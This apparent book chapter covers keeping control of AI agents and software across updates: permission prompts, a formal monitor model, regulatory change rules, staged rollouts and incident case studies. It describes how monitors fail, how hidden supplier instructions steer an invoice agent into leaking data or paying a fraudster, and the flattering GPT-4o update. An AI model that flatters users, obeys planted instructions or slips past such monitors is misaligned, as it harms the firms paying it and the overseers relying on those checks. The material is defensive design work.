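A request should start with what is new. The developer of a Firefox extension that cleans up Google's search links reduced its access from all websites to 193 Google domains. As *Revisiting permission prompt for Firefox extensions* (2017) recounts, Firefox told users that the update required new permissions, although it only removed access, and an angry review followed at once. During the code review that January, Firefox's developers had noted that the comparison of websites might need to be more complicated, but they left it for later.

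The request should also describe effects in terms the reader can check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows whatever the script contains. Surveyed developers who inspected their agents' code changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of changes gives people something concrete to check, though perhaps careful people simply tend both to inspect changes and to review risky actions closely.

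The prompt should also give the vendor's reason for requesting the permission. The Chrome Web Store requires developers to explain each permission they request, but the video extension's developer complains that users never see the explanation. A user on Mozilla's bug tracker described a similar problem with an extension that adds a reload button to the address bar, when an update asked for access to data on all websites. After a long search, the user worked out that the button now needed to distinguish an ordinary click from one with Shift or Ctrl held down. By then Firefox was no longer showing the prompt, and the user couldn't find it again to accept. A vendor can lie about its reason, so the prompt should attribute the reason to the vendor. The reason is still useful because users can check whether it matches the permission.

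Users need to be able to refuse a permission and keep using the software. Extension Workshop gives the example of a note-taking extension that asks for the user's location when they first add a map to a note. If they refuse, the note has no map, but everything else works. When an extension asks for several permissions at once, Firefox grants all of them or none, so the user can't refuse one without refusing the rest.

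For the invoice agent, a good request might read:

> The vendor is asking for version 2 to be allowed to send mail from the invoices address, so that it can send payment reminders. Version 1 can only read mail there. If you refuse, version 2 will still pay invoices but won't send reminders. You can also allow it to send mail only to the sixty registered suppliers.

macOS has a recent example of the narrower option. Apple announced in October 2026 that it would add controls to Full Disk Access, a permission that lets a Mac app read nearly all of the user's files. *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Apple was worried about the growing abilities of AI agents. The design appeared in a test version in November. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the default button now lets the user choose particular folders,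 while anyone who wants to grant full access has to confirm each type of data separately and enter a password. Apps can't tell the system which folders they need or find out which ones the user chose, so they will have trouble working around a refusal.

Apple uses the new questions only for new requests and states that permissions users have already granted remain in effect, so an agent that got full access through the old, less informative prompt keeps it. Millions of people therefore don't have to approve their backup software again, but the users who most needed the clearer explanation don't get it, because they answered before Apple provided it.

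A refusal should also last. An early version of Firefox's prompt came back at every daily check for updates, and gHacks' *Firefox's new WebExtensions Permissions update system* noted the continuing requests. One participant in Mozilla's discussion warned that people would quickly learn to ignore a badge that reappeared every day, and would then miss the next extension's request too. The designers answered that a refusal should count for one version, with no badge until the next. If a vendor releases every week, users would still be asked weekly about something they had already turned down. It would be better to keep the refusal in force until the vendor asks for something different or the user tries to use the missing feature.

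## Approving future changes in advance

A vendor that releases an update every week could ask the finance manager for a decision every week. Most of these decisions would be alike, so the manager might prefer to make them once, when first approving the agent. The manager could allow corrections to the code, allow a newer model if it passes a test, and require that any other change stop the agent until the manager has reviewed it. This approval covers versions that nobody has written yet, so its quality depends on how well the manager describes them.

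Zhang and Zhang give a formal account of how approving changes in advance could work for AI agents. Regulators of medical devices, cars and other software already use less formal versions, some of which are legally binding.

### A ceiling and a list

Zhang and Zhang call the problem authorisation continuity: when does an existing grant remain valid after the agent or its circumstances change? In their model, the user fixes three things when making the grant:

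- The effect ceiling, B, is the largest set of effects that the grant can ever allow. An effect is something that happens outside the agent, such as a payment to a particular account.
- The initial authority, P₀, is the part of B that the agent can use at the start.
- The transition envelope is the list of kinds of change that the grant survives.

Suppose the manager's ceiling allows the software to read the Invoices folder, pay the sixty registered suppliers up to €500 at a time, and send them mail. Version 1 starts with permission only to read the folder and pay the suppliers. The envelope of changes approved in advance lists corrections to the code and newer models from the same developer.

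A monitor outside the agent enforces all this. Whenever somebody proposes a new set of permissions for the agent, the monitor computes

P_t = P_proposed ∩ B

where P_t is the authority in force at time t. If version 2 proposes to read the whole mailbox and send mail to anyone, the intersection leaves it the Invoices folder and sixty addresses. Sending mail is still an expansion compared with version 1, so the monitor also waits for whatever evidence the grant demands, such as the bookkeeper's signature on ten sample reminders. The agent can give up authority without any evidence. No evidence can raise B, and only a new grant from the user can replace it.

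If any change since the grant is missing from the envelope's list, the monitor suspends the whole grant before the next protected action, even if every effect would have stayed within B.

| | Every change is on the list | Some change is not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal stays within B | The agent continues, with evidence for any expansion | The monitor suspends the grant |
| The proposal goes beyond B | The monitor cuts the proposal back to B | The monitor suspends the grant |

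The buyer of the QuickLens extension shows why a user might want an agent suspended even when it has gained no new powers. If a stranger bought the invoice agent's vendor, the stranger's software could make €500 payments to registered suppliers all night without exceeding the ceiling. A change of owner isn't on the manager's list, so the grant would end, but only if the monitor found out about the sale. Nothing in a software package records who owns its publisher.

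A grant in this model can also include a budget, which limits how many protected actions the agent may take. The firm's current permission has no such limit. A cap of forty payments a night would limit the nightly total to €20,000.

### The proof and its assumptions

Zhang and Zhang's theorem, which they call non-amplification, states that every protected effect lies within some ceiling that the user issued, however often the agent changes. The proof takes one line. Let *a* be an action that the monitor allows when the agent is in state S_t. Req(a) is the set of effects that the request covers, and Eff(S_t, a) is the set of effects that the action really has. Then

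Eff(S_t, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P_t ⊆ B

From left to right, the action does no more than the request covered, the monitor allowed the request only because the request lay within the active authority, and the active authority lies within B because the monitor computed it as an intersection with B. Every protected effect must go through the monitor, so the chain applies to all of them.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the theorem's assumptions. One is that every protected effect passes through the monitor. The firm can arrange this for payments by keeping the payment key in its own gateway. If the key is in a file the agent can read, the agent can send payments to the bank directly, and the theorem doesn't cover those payments.

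The assumption that Eff(S_t, a) ⊆ Req(a) is the hardest to satisfy. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which every other assumption holds, but the monitor's record of the agent is out of date. A coding agent may edit one project and run its tests, and has no tool that can reach the network. Someone then adds such a tool, and the agent's software reloads its settings without updating the monitor. The agent requests a test run, with the results sent to the new server. The monitor classifies this as a request to run tests and allows it. Each repetition sends more data outside the ceiling, so the damage has no limit, even though the monitor applies its rule correctly every time.

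Firms should check whether their monitor detects changes before they refine the wording of its rules. The monitor's estimate of what the agent can do need not be exact, but any error must be an overestimate. An exact calculation is impossible in general, because an agent that can run arbitrary commands can run programs whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. A monitor that errs this way will suspend some harmless versions.

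The theorem also assumes a limit on the authority one agent can pass to another. In Zhang and Zhang's detailed version, a helper agent gets no more authority than its parent has and no more than its part of the job needs. Each action must also fall entirely under one grant. Otherwise an agent with narrow grants from two users, one for reading personnel files and one for writing to suppliers, could combine them to justify an action that neither user had approved.

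Finally, the agent must be unable to change the monitor. This is easy to arrange at first, but the monitor is also software and will need updates. If the gateway's maker installs them automatically, the firm has the same problem with the monitor as it has with the agent. Zhang and Zhang require a separate update path with higher authority. In practice, somebody at the firm would have to approve each gateway update, which is manageable if the gateway is small and rarely changes.

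Even when all four assumptions hold, the theorem limits individual effects, but not the flow of information between them. For example, the agent may read an invoice and pay a supplier, since both effects are within B. If a fraudster controls one of the sixty registered suppliers, a hidden instruction could make the agent combine these permitted effects by copying another supplier's prices into the reference line of a €1 payment.

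The proof does not use the envelope. The ceiling would hold even if the grant survived every possible change, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a particular list is a good one. The manager cares most about whether version 2 is still fit to use the authority, and that depends on the part of the model that has no guarantee.

### Six kinds of change

To help users write the list, Zhang and Zhang sort changes into six classes by why an old grant might no longer fit. Here is how they could apply to the invoice agent:

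| Class | What might change | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The vendor switches the model or rewrites the instructions | Replay old invoices, and continue only if the list covers this kind of change |
| Capability | The agent gains a translation service, or the payment connector gets new code | Work out again what the agent can cause, then reduce its authority or ask for a specific addition |
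| Delegation | Version 2 passes difficult bills to another company's agent | Give the helper that one bill and no right to pay |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting reminders to sending them | Keep a separate permission for sending, and check before it begins |
| Trust context | The agent stores a sentence from a supplier's email as a rule for later | Record where the rule came from, and have someone review it before a payment depends on it |
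| Enforcement | An update switches off the payment log or the €500 check | Stop until someone with higher authority has restored it |

The classes overlap. For example, a stored sentence that the agent later follows as an instruction belongs under both trust context and control state. Whether a change in a class ends the grant depends on what the manager wrote.

The task class includes changes that comparing software versions would not reveal. When the agent goes from drafting to sending, its code, model and tools can stay the same, but a mistake now reaches a supplier. Zhang and Zhang prove that the authority a task needs can change without any change to the agent. A certificate tied to the tool list, such as Zhou's, would stay valid after such a change.

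They also show that a task may have no single smallest set of permissions. To find a missing invoice, the agent might search the firm's archive or log in to the supplier's website. Permission for either would be enough, and neither permission includes the other, so the manager cannot calculate which one belongs in B.

Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that they have no general method for choosing the ceiling. Payments are one of the easier cases because amounts and account numbers are simple to list, whereas few people could list every effect that a coding agent should be able to have. The model is also untested. Zhang and Zhang suggest repeating tasks before and after controlled changes and counting how often old grants persist, the changed agent escapes its original limits, a harmless change suspends it, and users have to approve it again. The last two counts are needed to judge whether a good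 list would save the manager any work.

### How regulators do it

Regulators have had to write such lists for real products. The table compares five sets of rules: the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules on change control plans for medical devices, UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software, the US government's FedRAMP programme for cloud services, and the EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act.

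| Rules | What triggers a new approval | Who decides | What can go ahead without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | A significant change that is not in the plan, or that the manufacturer makes by a different method | The manufacturer classifies the change; FDA approves the plan and any new submission | Changes that are in the plan and pass its tests |
| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects what the vehicle's approval covers | The manufacturer assesses the update; the approval authority decides on any extension | Other updates, which the manufacturer records |
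| FedRAMP | A move to a different certification class | The provider classifies the change | All other changes, most of the larger ones with notice |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance, or a new intended purpose | The provider, with an outside assessor for some systems | Changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start, or that leave compliance and purpose alone |
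| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A change that affects compliance with the security requirements, or a new intended purpose | The manufacturer, with an outside assessor for some products | Most security fixes and minor feature updates |

In all five, the developer is the first to judge whether its own change needs approval. It knows the change best, but it also saves time and money by calling the change minor. The rules differ mainly in how they limit that incentive.

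### Medical devices

A manufacturer normally needs FDA's authorisation for each change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law allows FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and changes that follow the plan then need no further submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for an AI device describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

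Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model on new scans and accept images from another make of scanner. The plan couldn't allow the program to start looking for tumours, because every change must stay within the device's intended use. The intended use works like an effect ceiling, and the description of changes works like a transition envelope. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission, just as replacing B requires a new grant.

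FDA's list is stricter than Zhang and Zhang's because each entry has its own tests and a pass mark set in advance. If a change fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, which leaves some room for a manufacturer to look for an unrelated cause so that it can retest. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can ask for its seizure or for a court order.

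The invoice firm could pair changes with tests in the same way. "Newer models from the same developer" is a weak entry on its own, since successive models can behave very differently. A better entry would accept a newer model only if it pays no wrong account in the 900 invoices from the manager's trial and chooses a different type of outcome from version 1 in less than 3% of them. The manager would set the 3% limit before seeing the new model, so that an attractive new feature couldn't become a reason to raise it.

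FDA recommends keeping the number of planned changes small and each one specific. It will consider plans in which the software installs its own changes, and suggests that manufacturers set limits on these changes. Manufacturers should tell users in the device's labelling that it has a plan and that updates may alter its performance.

FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and its page lists that version as final. Unlike the 2022 law, the guidance isn't binding. Devices based on generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from fixed answers, may eventually get different treatment. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on them on 18 August. The paper proposes no change of policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), and has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

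One idea in the paper, as reported by the law firm Katten, is that monitoring may have to cover the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which a manufacturer builds its own. A change control plan binds the manufacturer, but the foundation model's developer may be another company that never agreed to the plan. The manufacturer would then need a contract that fixes the model version or guarantees notice of changes.

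Other countries may follow the American approach. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans.

### Cars

In the EU and many other places, a car model needs type approval before anyone can sell it. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers later changes to the software, including over-the-air updates. The approval authority first examines how the manufacturer manages updates and issues a certificate that lasts for up to three years. The manufacturer must then assess and record whether each update affects a system that the type approval covers.

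A new street map normally won't affect a car's approval, but a change to the braking software may. If it does, the manufacturer has to go to the approval authority, which can extend the existing approval or require more tests. The car stores an identification number for the software relevant to its approval. The manufacturer has to change this number when an update leads to an extension or a new approval, so an inspector can use it to check that the car has the approved software.

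The FDA approves a list of changes, but here the authority approves the manufacturer's process for sorting them. This suits a product with dozens of computers and frequent updates, because nobody has to predict each change. It also relies more on the manufacturer, because the authority doesn't examine updates in advance if the manufacturer has classed them as irrelevant. An honest sorting mistake could put unapproved braking software on the road with the old identification number.

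The regulation also requires the manufacturer to tell the user, before an update is installed, what it is for and which functions it changes. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must be able to restore the previous software or put itself into a safe state. The EU has applied these rules to new vehicles generally since July 2024.

### Cloud services for the US government

FedRAMP assesses cloud services that federal agencies want to use. Until 2026, providers had to request permission for significant changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that providers could switch to giving notice. The old requirement had encouraged companies to build separate versions of their services for the government, and FedRAMP wants agencies to get new features without undue delay.

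FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes as follows:

- Routine recurring changes, such as ordinary patches and refreshed access tokens, need no notice.
- Adaptive changes, such as a system upgrade with complicated steps, need a notice within ten business days after the provider finishes.
- Transformative changes, such as replacing an outside service that handles much of the data, need notices at least thirty and ten business days before they start. More notices follow within five business days of finishing the change and of checking it.
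- A change of certification class needs a new assessment.

Adding a model to an approved AI service counts as an adaptive change if it doesn't expose federal data to a new service. An agency using something like the invoice agent might therefore hear about the new model two weeks after it went live. By then, the agent could have paid over 400 invoices. Training a model on federal data would be a transformative change, and the agency would get about six weeks' warning.

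These rules replace most re-authorisation with notification. An agency can reconsider whether to use the service, but notification does not let it veto the change. FedRAMP may still require prior approval, as a sanction, from a provider under a formal plan to correct its failings. Providers must also keep records of how they classified each change and show them to FedRAMP on request, which makes it riskier for them to label a large change as routine.

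In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change first and supply the notices and the assessment afterwards. The invoice firm's list should include a similar exception for revoking a leaked key. An exception that also let the vendor add permissions would be easy to abuse, because the vendor decides what counts as an emergency.

Providers have been able to adopt the rules since 4 July 2026. Existing services must follow them from January 2027, with a grace period until June for those on FedRAMP's older certification route. The rules are due to remain valid until the end of 2028.

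### Two EU laws

Both EU laws use the term "substantial modification" for a change that requires a fresh look, but they define it differently.

The AI Act applies the term "substantial modification" to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that pays invoices would probably not be high-risk. Under Article 3, a modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the law's requirements) and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A substantially modified system must go through a new assessment, even if it stays with the same customer. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43 in effect allows a transition envelope, because it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

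For many high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it writes the list of changes, judges whether a given change is on it, and checks the result. Market surveillance authorities can inspect the documentation later, but unlike under the FDA's process, no outsider has to agree to the list in advance. A customer that substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk hiring agent, for example, takes on the provider's legal duties if the agent remains high-risk.

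Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that connects to a device or network. It counts a change as substantial if it affects compliance with the law's security requirements or alters the purpose for which the product was assessed. Under its recitals, which explain the law's aims, a security update that lowers risk and doesn't change the purpose is normally not substantial. The same is true of a small feature, such as another menu language. A new way of entering data into a program may be substantial, because it gives attackers another way in.

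The Act also requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from updates that change functions. Where applicable, security updates must install automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out. If the invoice agent's vendor followed these rules and the correction for double payments closed a security hole, the correction could arrive overnight. The feature for sending reminders would come in a separate update, which the manager could refuse without leaving the hole open.

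Security fixes are harder to separate from other changes in an AI model. A vendor can correct one line of code without changing the rest, but a newly trained model that better resists hidden instructions may also read German invoices differently. The vendor could probably rely on the words "where technically feasible" to avoid separating the two. The firm would then have to test even security updates before accepting them, which would cause some delay.

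Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents under the Act since 11 September 2026, but its rules on updates don't take effect until 11 December 2027. Products on the market by then are exempt from most of the Act unless somebody substantially modifies them later. Manufacturers of older products therefore have a strong reason to describe their updates as minor.

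### Many small changes

A list of permitted changes has an obvious weakness: a series of changes can all be on the list and still turn the agent into something that the manager would never have approved. Suppose the manager approved the agent with the original payment key, which can pay any account, and the list permits improvements to the agent's memory, its instructions and its model. Over one year, the vendor makes three changes:

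1. In February, the agent begins to remember corrections from suppliers, so that it doesn't have to ask twice.
2. In June, the vendor shortens the instructions. The agent should now use "the supplier details on file", which covers both the registered list and its own notes.
3. In October, a newer model stops asking for help when it has all the details it needs.

Each change is reasonable and passes its test. In November, a fraudster writes that a supplier has moved to a new bank. The agent makes a note, finds the note when the next bill arrives, and pays the fraudster without asking anyone. The January version would have looked up the account in the registered list.

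Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and describe it as the main open problem in their model. Their envelope checks each change against the list separately, so any sequence of permitted changes passes. They suggest that, before each action, the monitor also estimate everything the agent could now bring about and check that this is still within the ceiling. In this example, the check would have found nothing, because the key could always be used to pay any account. A ceiling that allowed payments only to the sixty registered accounts would have stopped the payment at any point in the year.

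*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents that learn from their own work can drift in this way without an attacker. Such an agent keeps whatever helped it finish a task. A note that was useful once may later serve as an instruction, and then as a reason to use a tool, although nobody decided that it should have that much influence. Chen and colleagues treat success as evidence that a note is useful, not as permission to use it more widely. They recommend checking what a piece of stored information is allowed to influence each time its role changes. For the invoice agent, that check belongs at the point where something a supplier wrote becomes an instruction to pay an account.

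As with gains in a model's ability, tests should compare each update with version 1 and not only with the previous version. Otherwise, twelve monthly updates that each changed the type of outcome on 3% of invoices could together change it on up to 36% without failing a test. Measured against version 1, the vendor's improvements would eventually add up to more change than the approval allows, and the vendor would have to ask for a new one.

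FDA's rules deal with drift best. The manufacturer must test a modified device against both the original and the last modified version, and must describe in advance the combined effect of all the planned changes. The rules also prevent one product's drift from becoming the starting point for the next. Many manufacturers win clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes, unless FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission.

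The other regimes are weaker at dealing with changes that accumulate. FedRAMP's notification rules classify each change separately. Providers must keep twelve months of notices, so an agency could read them together, but routine changes produce no notices. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to renew the certificate for their update process every three years, but the renewal checks the process rather than the accumulated changes to a car. Both EU definitions refer to a single change and give no method for adding several together. They measure compliance against fixed requirements, so a change that breaches one should count as substantial however small it is. But a system can change a great deal over many updates while still meeting every requirement.

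The manager could also set the advance approval to expire, for example after one year or ten updates, whichever comes first. Expiry would lead to a single review of everything that had changed since the original trial, unlike macOS's monthly prompts. A ten-update limit would not have prevented the November fraud, which took only three updates, but it would limit how long such a combination of updates could go unnoticed. The reviewer could test the whole agent with a forged change of bank details instead of testing each new part.

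If the review finds a problem, restoring an older model may not remove it, because the fraudster's note would still be in the agent's memory. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers on agents that change themselves and found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent resumes learning. The firm would have to delete the note and anything the agent derived from it, then send the forged email again to see whether the agent still pays.

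## Releasing to a few before many

The manager's list allows a newer model if it passes a replay of 900 old invoices. But a replay runs with payments switched off and contains only the kinds of bill that suppliers have already sent, so some faults will first appear when version 2 handles real money. To limit how many customers such a fault can reach, the vendor can use a staged rollout, releasing version 2 to a small share of customers and widening the release only if checks pass.

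New programs and configuration changes trigger most of Google's incidents, according to the company's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large services. Engineers call the first group to receive a release a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* gives an estimate from Waze, the navigation company where Davidovich works, that canary releases can prevent a quarter of Waze's incidents.

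### From the vendor's office to every customer

Suppose the invoice agent's vendor has 2,000 customers, each making about 50 payments a day. It could release version 2 in six steps:

1. The vendor pays its own bills with version 2 for a week, so the first people to suffer from a fault are the ones who can correct it.
2. It moves 20 customers (1%) to version 2. They should differ in size and country, because keen volunteers may all have tidy invoices.
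3. It compares them with similar customers who are still on version 1, over the same days.
4. It waits until the first group has made enough payments, of enough kinds, for the comparison to mean something.
5. It widens the release to 10% of customers, then half, then everyone, and waits again after each step.
6. If version 2 meets a stop condition at any point, nobody else gets it, and the vendor returns the customers who have it to version 1.

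Large companies can learn a lot from the first step. Weber (2024) explains in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint's Safe Deployment Practices* that Microsoft sends monthly updates to its security software first to hundreds of thousands of employees and millions of internal devices. The invoice agent's vendor has only its own bills to test on, and they are probably in one language.

The third step needs two groups at the same time because payments vary from day to day. If the vendor moved everyone to the new version on a Monday and compared the results with the day before, it would be comparing a working day with a Sunday. The vendor also has to count errors separately for each version. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of the time but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the error rate for the whole service is 1%, which might be mistaken for normal variation.

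How long to wait between stages depends on the service. Graphite, which sells code-review tools, quotes Amazon's rules for its cloud services. A typical release waits at least one hour after the single-machine stage, at least twelve hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group. The rules can also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests of one type. A hundred requests are enough to expose a fault that affects 3% of requests, but probably not one that affects one in a thousand.

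The vendor should write the stop conditions before the rollout begins, as the manager would with the 3% limit for a new model. For the invoice agent, one payment to an unregistered account could stop the rollout, while late payments might stop it only if they are clearly more common than in the version 1 group. Missing reports should count as a failure, since an agent that has crashed reports no errors. Google recommends using no more than about a dozen measures, because each extra one can raise false alarms, and staff who get too many false alarms may ignore the checks or turn them off.

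### How many payments it takes

If a fault affects each payment independently with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n payments is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 95% gives n ≈ 3/p:

| Fault affects | Payments needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | One customer, 50 payments a day | First group of 20 customers, 1,000 payments a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | Just over a day | An hour and a half |
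| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 months | 30 days |

If 300 payments in a row are correct, the firm can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%, but it can't conclude much about a fault that affects one payment in a thousand.

These figures apply to faults that never occur in version 1, such as a payment to an account outside the registered list. If version 1 makes the same kind of mistake less often, the firm has to compare two rates, which takes many more payments. Suppose version 1 gets 0.5% of payments wrong and version 2 gets 1% wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs

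n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995] / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

An agent that makes 50 payments a day needs 94 days to reach 4,700, and version 1 must handle as many payments over the same period. If a single firm splits its 50 daily payments between the two versions, the comparison takes more than six months, during which a vendor that releases every week would have replaced version 2 about 26 times. A trial by one customer can therefore find gross faults, but it can't show that a new version's error rate has doubled from a low level. The vendor's first group would reach 4,700 payments in five days.

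The vendor often doesn't know which payments were wrong. It can see that the payment service accepted a request, but only the customer's bookkeeper or the supplier knows that the amount should have been €1,200. A vendor that wants to use these numbers has to collect corrections from its first customers and wait for them to arrive. For overnight jobs, Google advises running the trial for at least one complete piece of work. A payment is arguably complete only when someone has checked it against the bank statement, which may be at the end of the month.

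A firm on its own can save time by giving both versions the same bills, which Google calls traffic teeing. Version 1 pays as usual, while version 2 reads copies and records what it would have paid, without access to the payment key. The firm then checks only the bills on which the versions disagree. In the best case, where version 2 repeats all of version 1's mistakes and adds its own, about 1,600 bills, or 32 days at 50 a day, are enough to detect the same doubling. Comparing bill by bill also reveals regressions when the two versions have similar overall error rates, but it can't detect faults in making the payments, such as a connector that sends each request twice.

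Payments aren't quite independent, though all of this arithmetic assumes they are. If version 2 misreads one supplier's layout, it will misread every bill from that supplier, so 3,000 payments to sixty suppliers contain less information than 3,000 unrelated ones. Checking the results every morning and stopping at the first significant difference also raises the risk of a false alarm well above 5%, unless the vendor sets a stricter threshold for the early checks.

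### CrowdStrike's unstaged content

CrowdStrike makes security software for companies. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch and block other programs. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company already released new versions of the software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

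The program also receives frequent files of detection rules, which describe suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike treated these as configuration data and did not release them in stages. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released a file containing two new rules, and Windows computers that loaded it began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then it had affected 8.5 million devices. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

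CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two numbers. A type of rule introduced that February had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first, because all the earlier rules of this type, and the tests, accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never looked up the missing value. One of the new rules required a particular match in that field. When the program applied it, it tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and because it was running in the kernel, Windows crashed too. A separate checking program had passed the rule because it was written to expect 21 values.

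CrowdStrike had released the file partly because four earlier rules of the same type had worked in customers' systems. That was weak evidence, since none of the four had used the 21st field. Releasing the file to a few dozen machines first and waiting a short time would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because it occurred the next time Windows reported a certain routine kind of event.

Staying a version or two behind did not protect customers running version 7.11 or later, because CrowdStrike delivered the rules separately from the program. Those customers controlled when new code could run with kernel access, but CrowdStrike decided when that code would receive new rules. An AI agent's instructions can bypass a staged rollout in the same way if the vendor stages only the agent's code.

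CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made the program check the length of its list, and began testing every field with a specific match. It also began releasing rules in stages, waiting after each one. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers can now hold their systems at a chosen version of the rules, and the program switches to a safe mode when it detects repeated crashes. Security companies in Microsoft's partner programme must now release updates gradually and monitor the results, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025).

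Other companies still did not stage configuration changes. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange"* (2026) describes two outages at Cloudflare in late 2025 that followed configuration changes applied worldwide almost instantly. The first, on 18 November, disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. The second, on 5 December, affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. In May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had completed work that would have prevented both outages, including making configuration changes safer.

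### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital released its update in stages but still lost over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to exchanges until each customer's order was complete.

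The program contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test the function again. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.

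From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed because Knight didn't require a second person to check.

On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and about $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold. It lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the program ran.

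Knight's permission to trade had not changed, so the exchanges accepted its orders, much as the payment service accepts any payment of €500 or less with a valid key. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account in which the unwanted positions built up, but nothing connected the limit to the program that sent orders. Knight relied on people to watch its main risk monitor, which didn't show the limits.

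The days of staged installation probably revealed nothing because the exchange's programme hadn't started, so no orders would yet have carried the reused flag. The first useful warning came at about 8:01 on 1 August, when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

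During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse because those servers still had Power Peg, and the flag now started it there too.

A staged rollout deliberately keeps two versions running at once, and Knight's two versions gave the same flag different meanings. Using a new flag would have avoided the problem, as would checking a list of the code on each server before sending the first flagged order. The SEC thought even a written requirement for a simple second check could have prevented the losses.

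### A trial that users liked

The first users of a faulty version may prefer it to the old one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and found that the new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI had tested the model on standard sets of questions, with generally good results. It had also given the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old version. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for flattery and decided to trust the users' reactions.

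The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then spent two days watching the results, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce its flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

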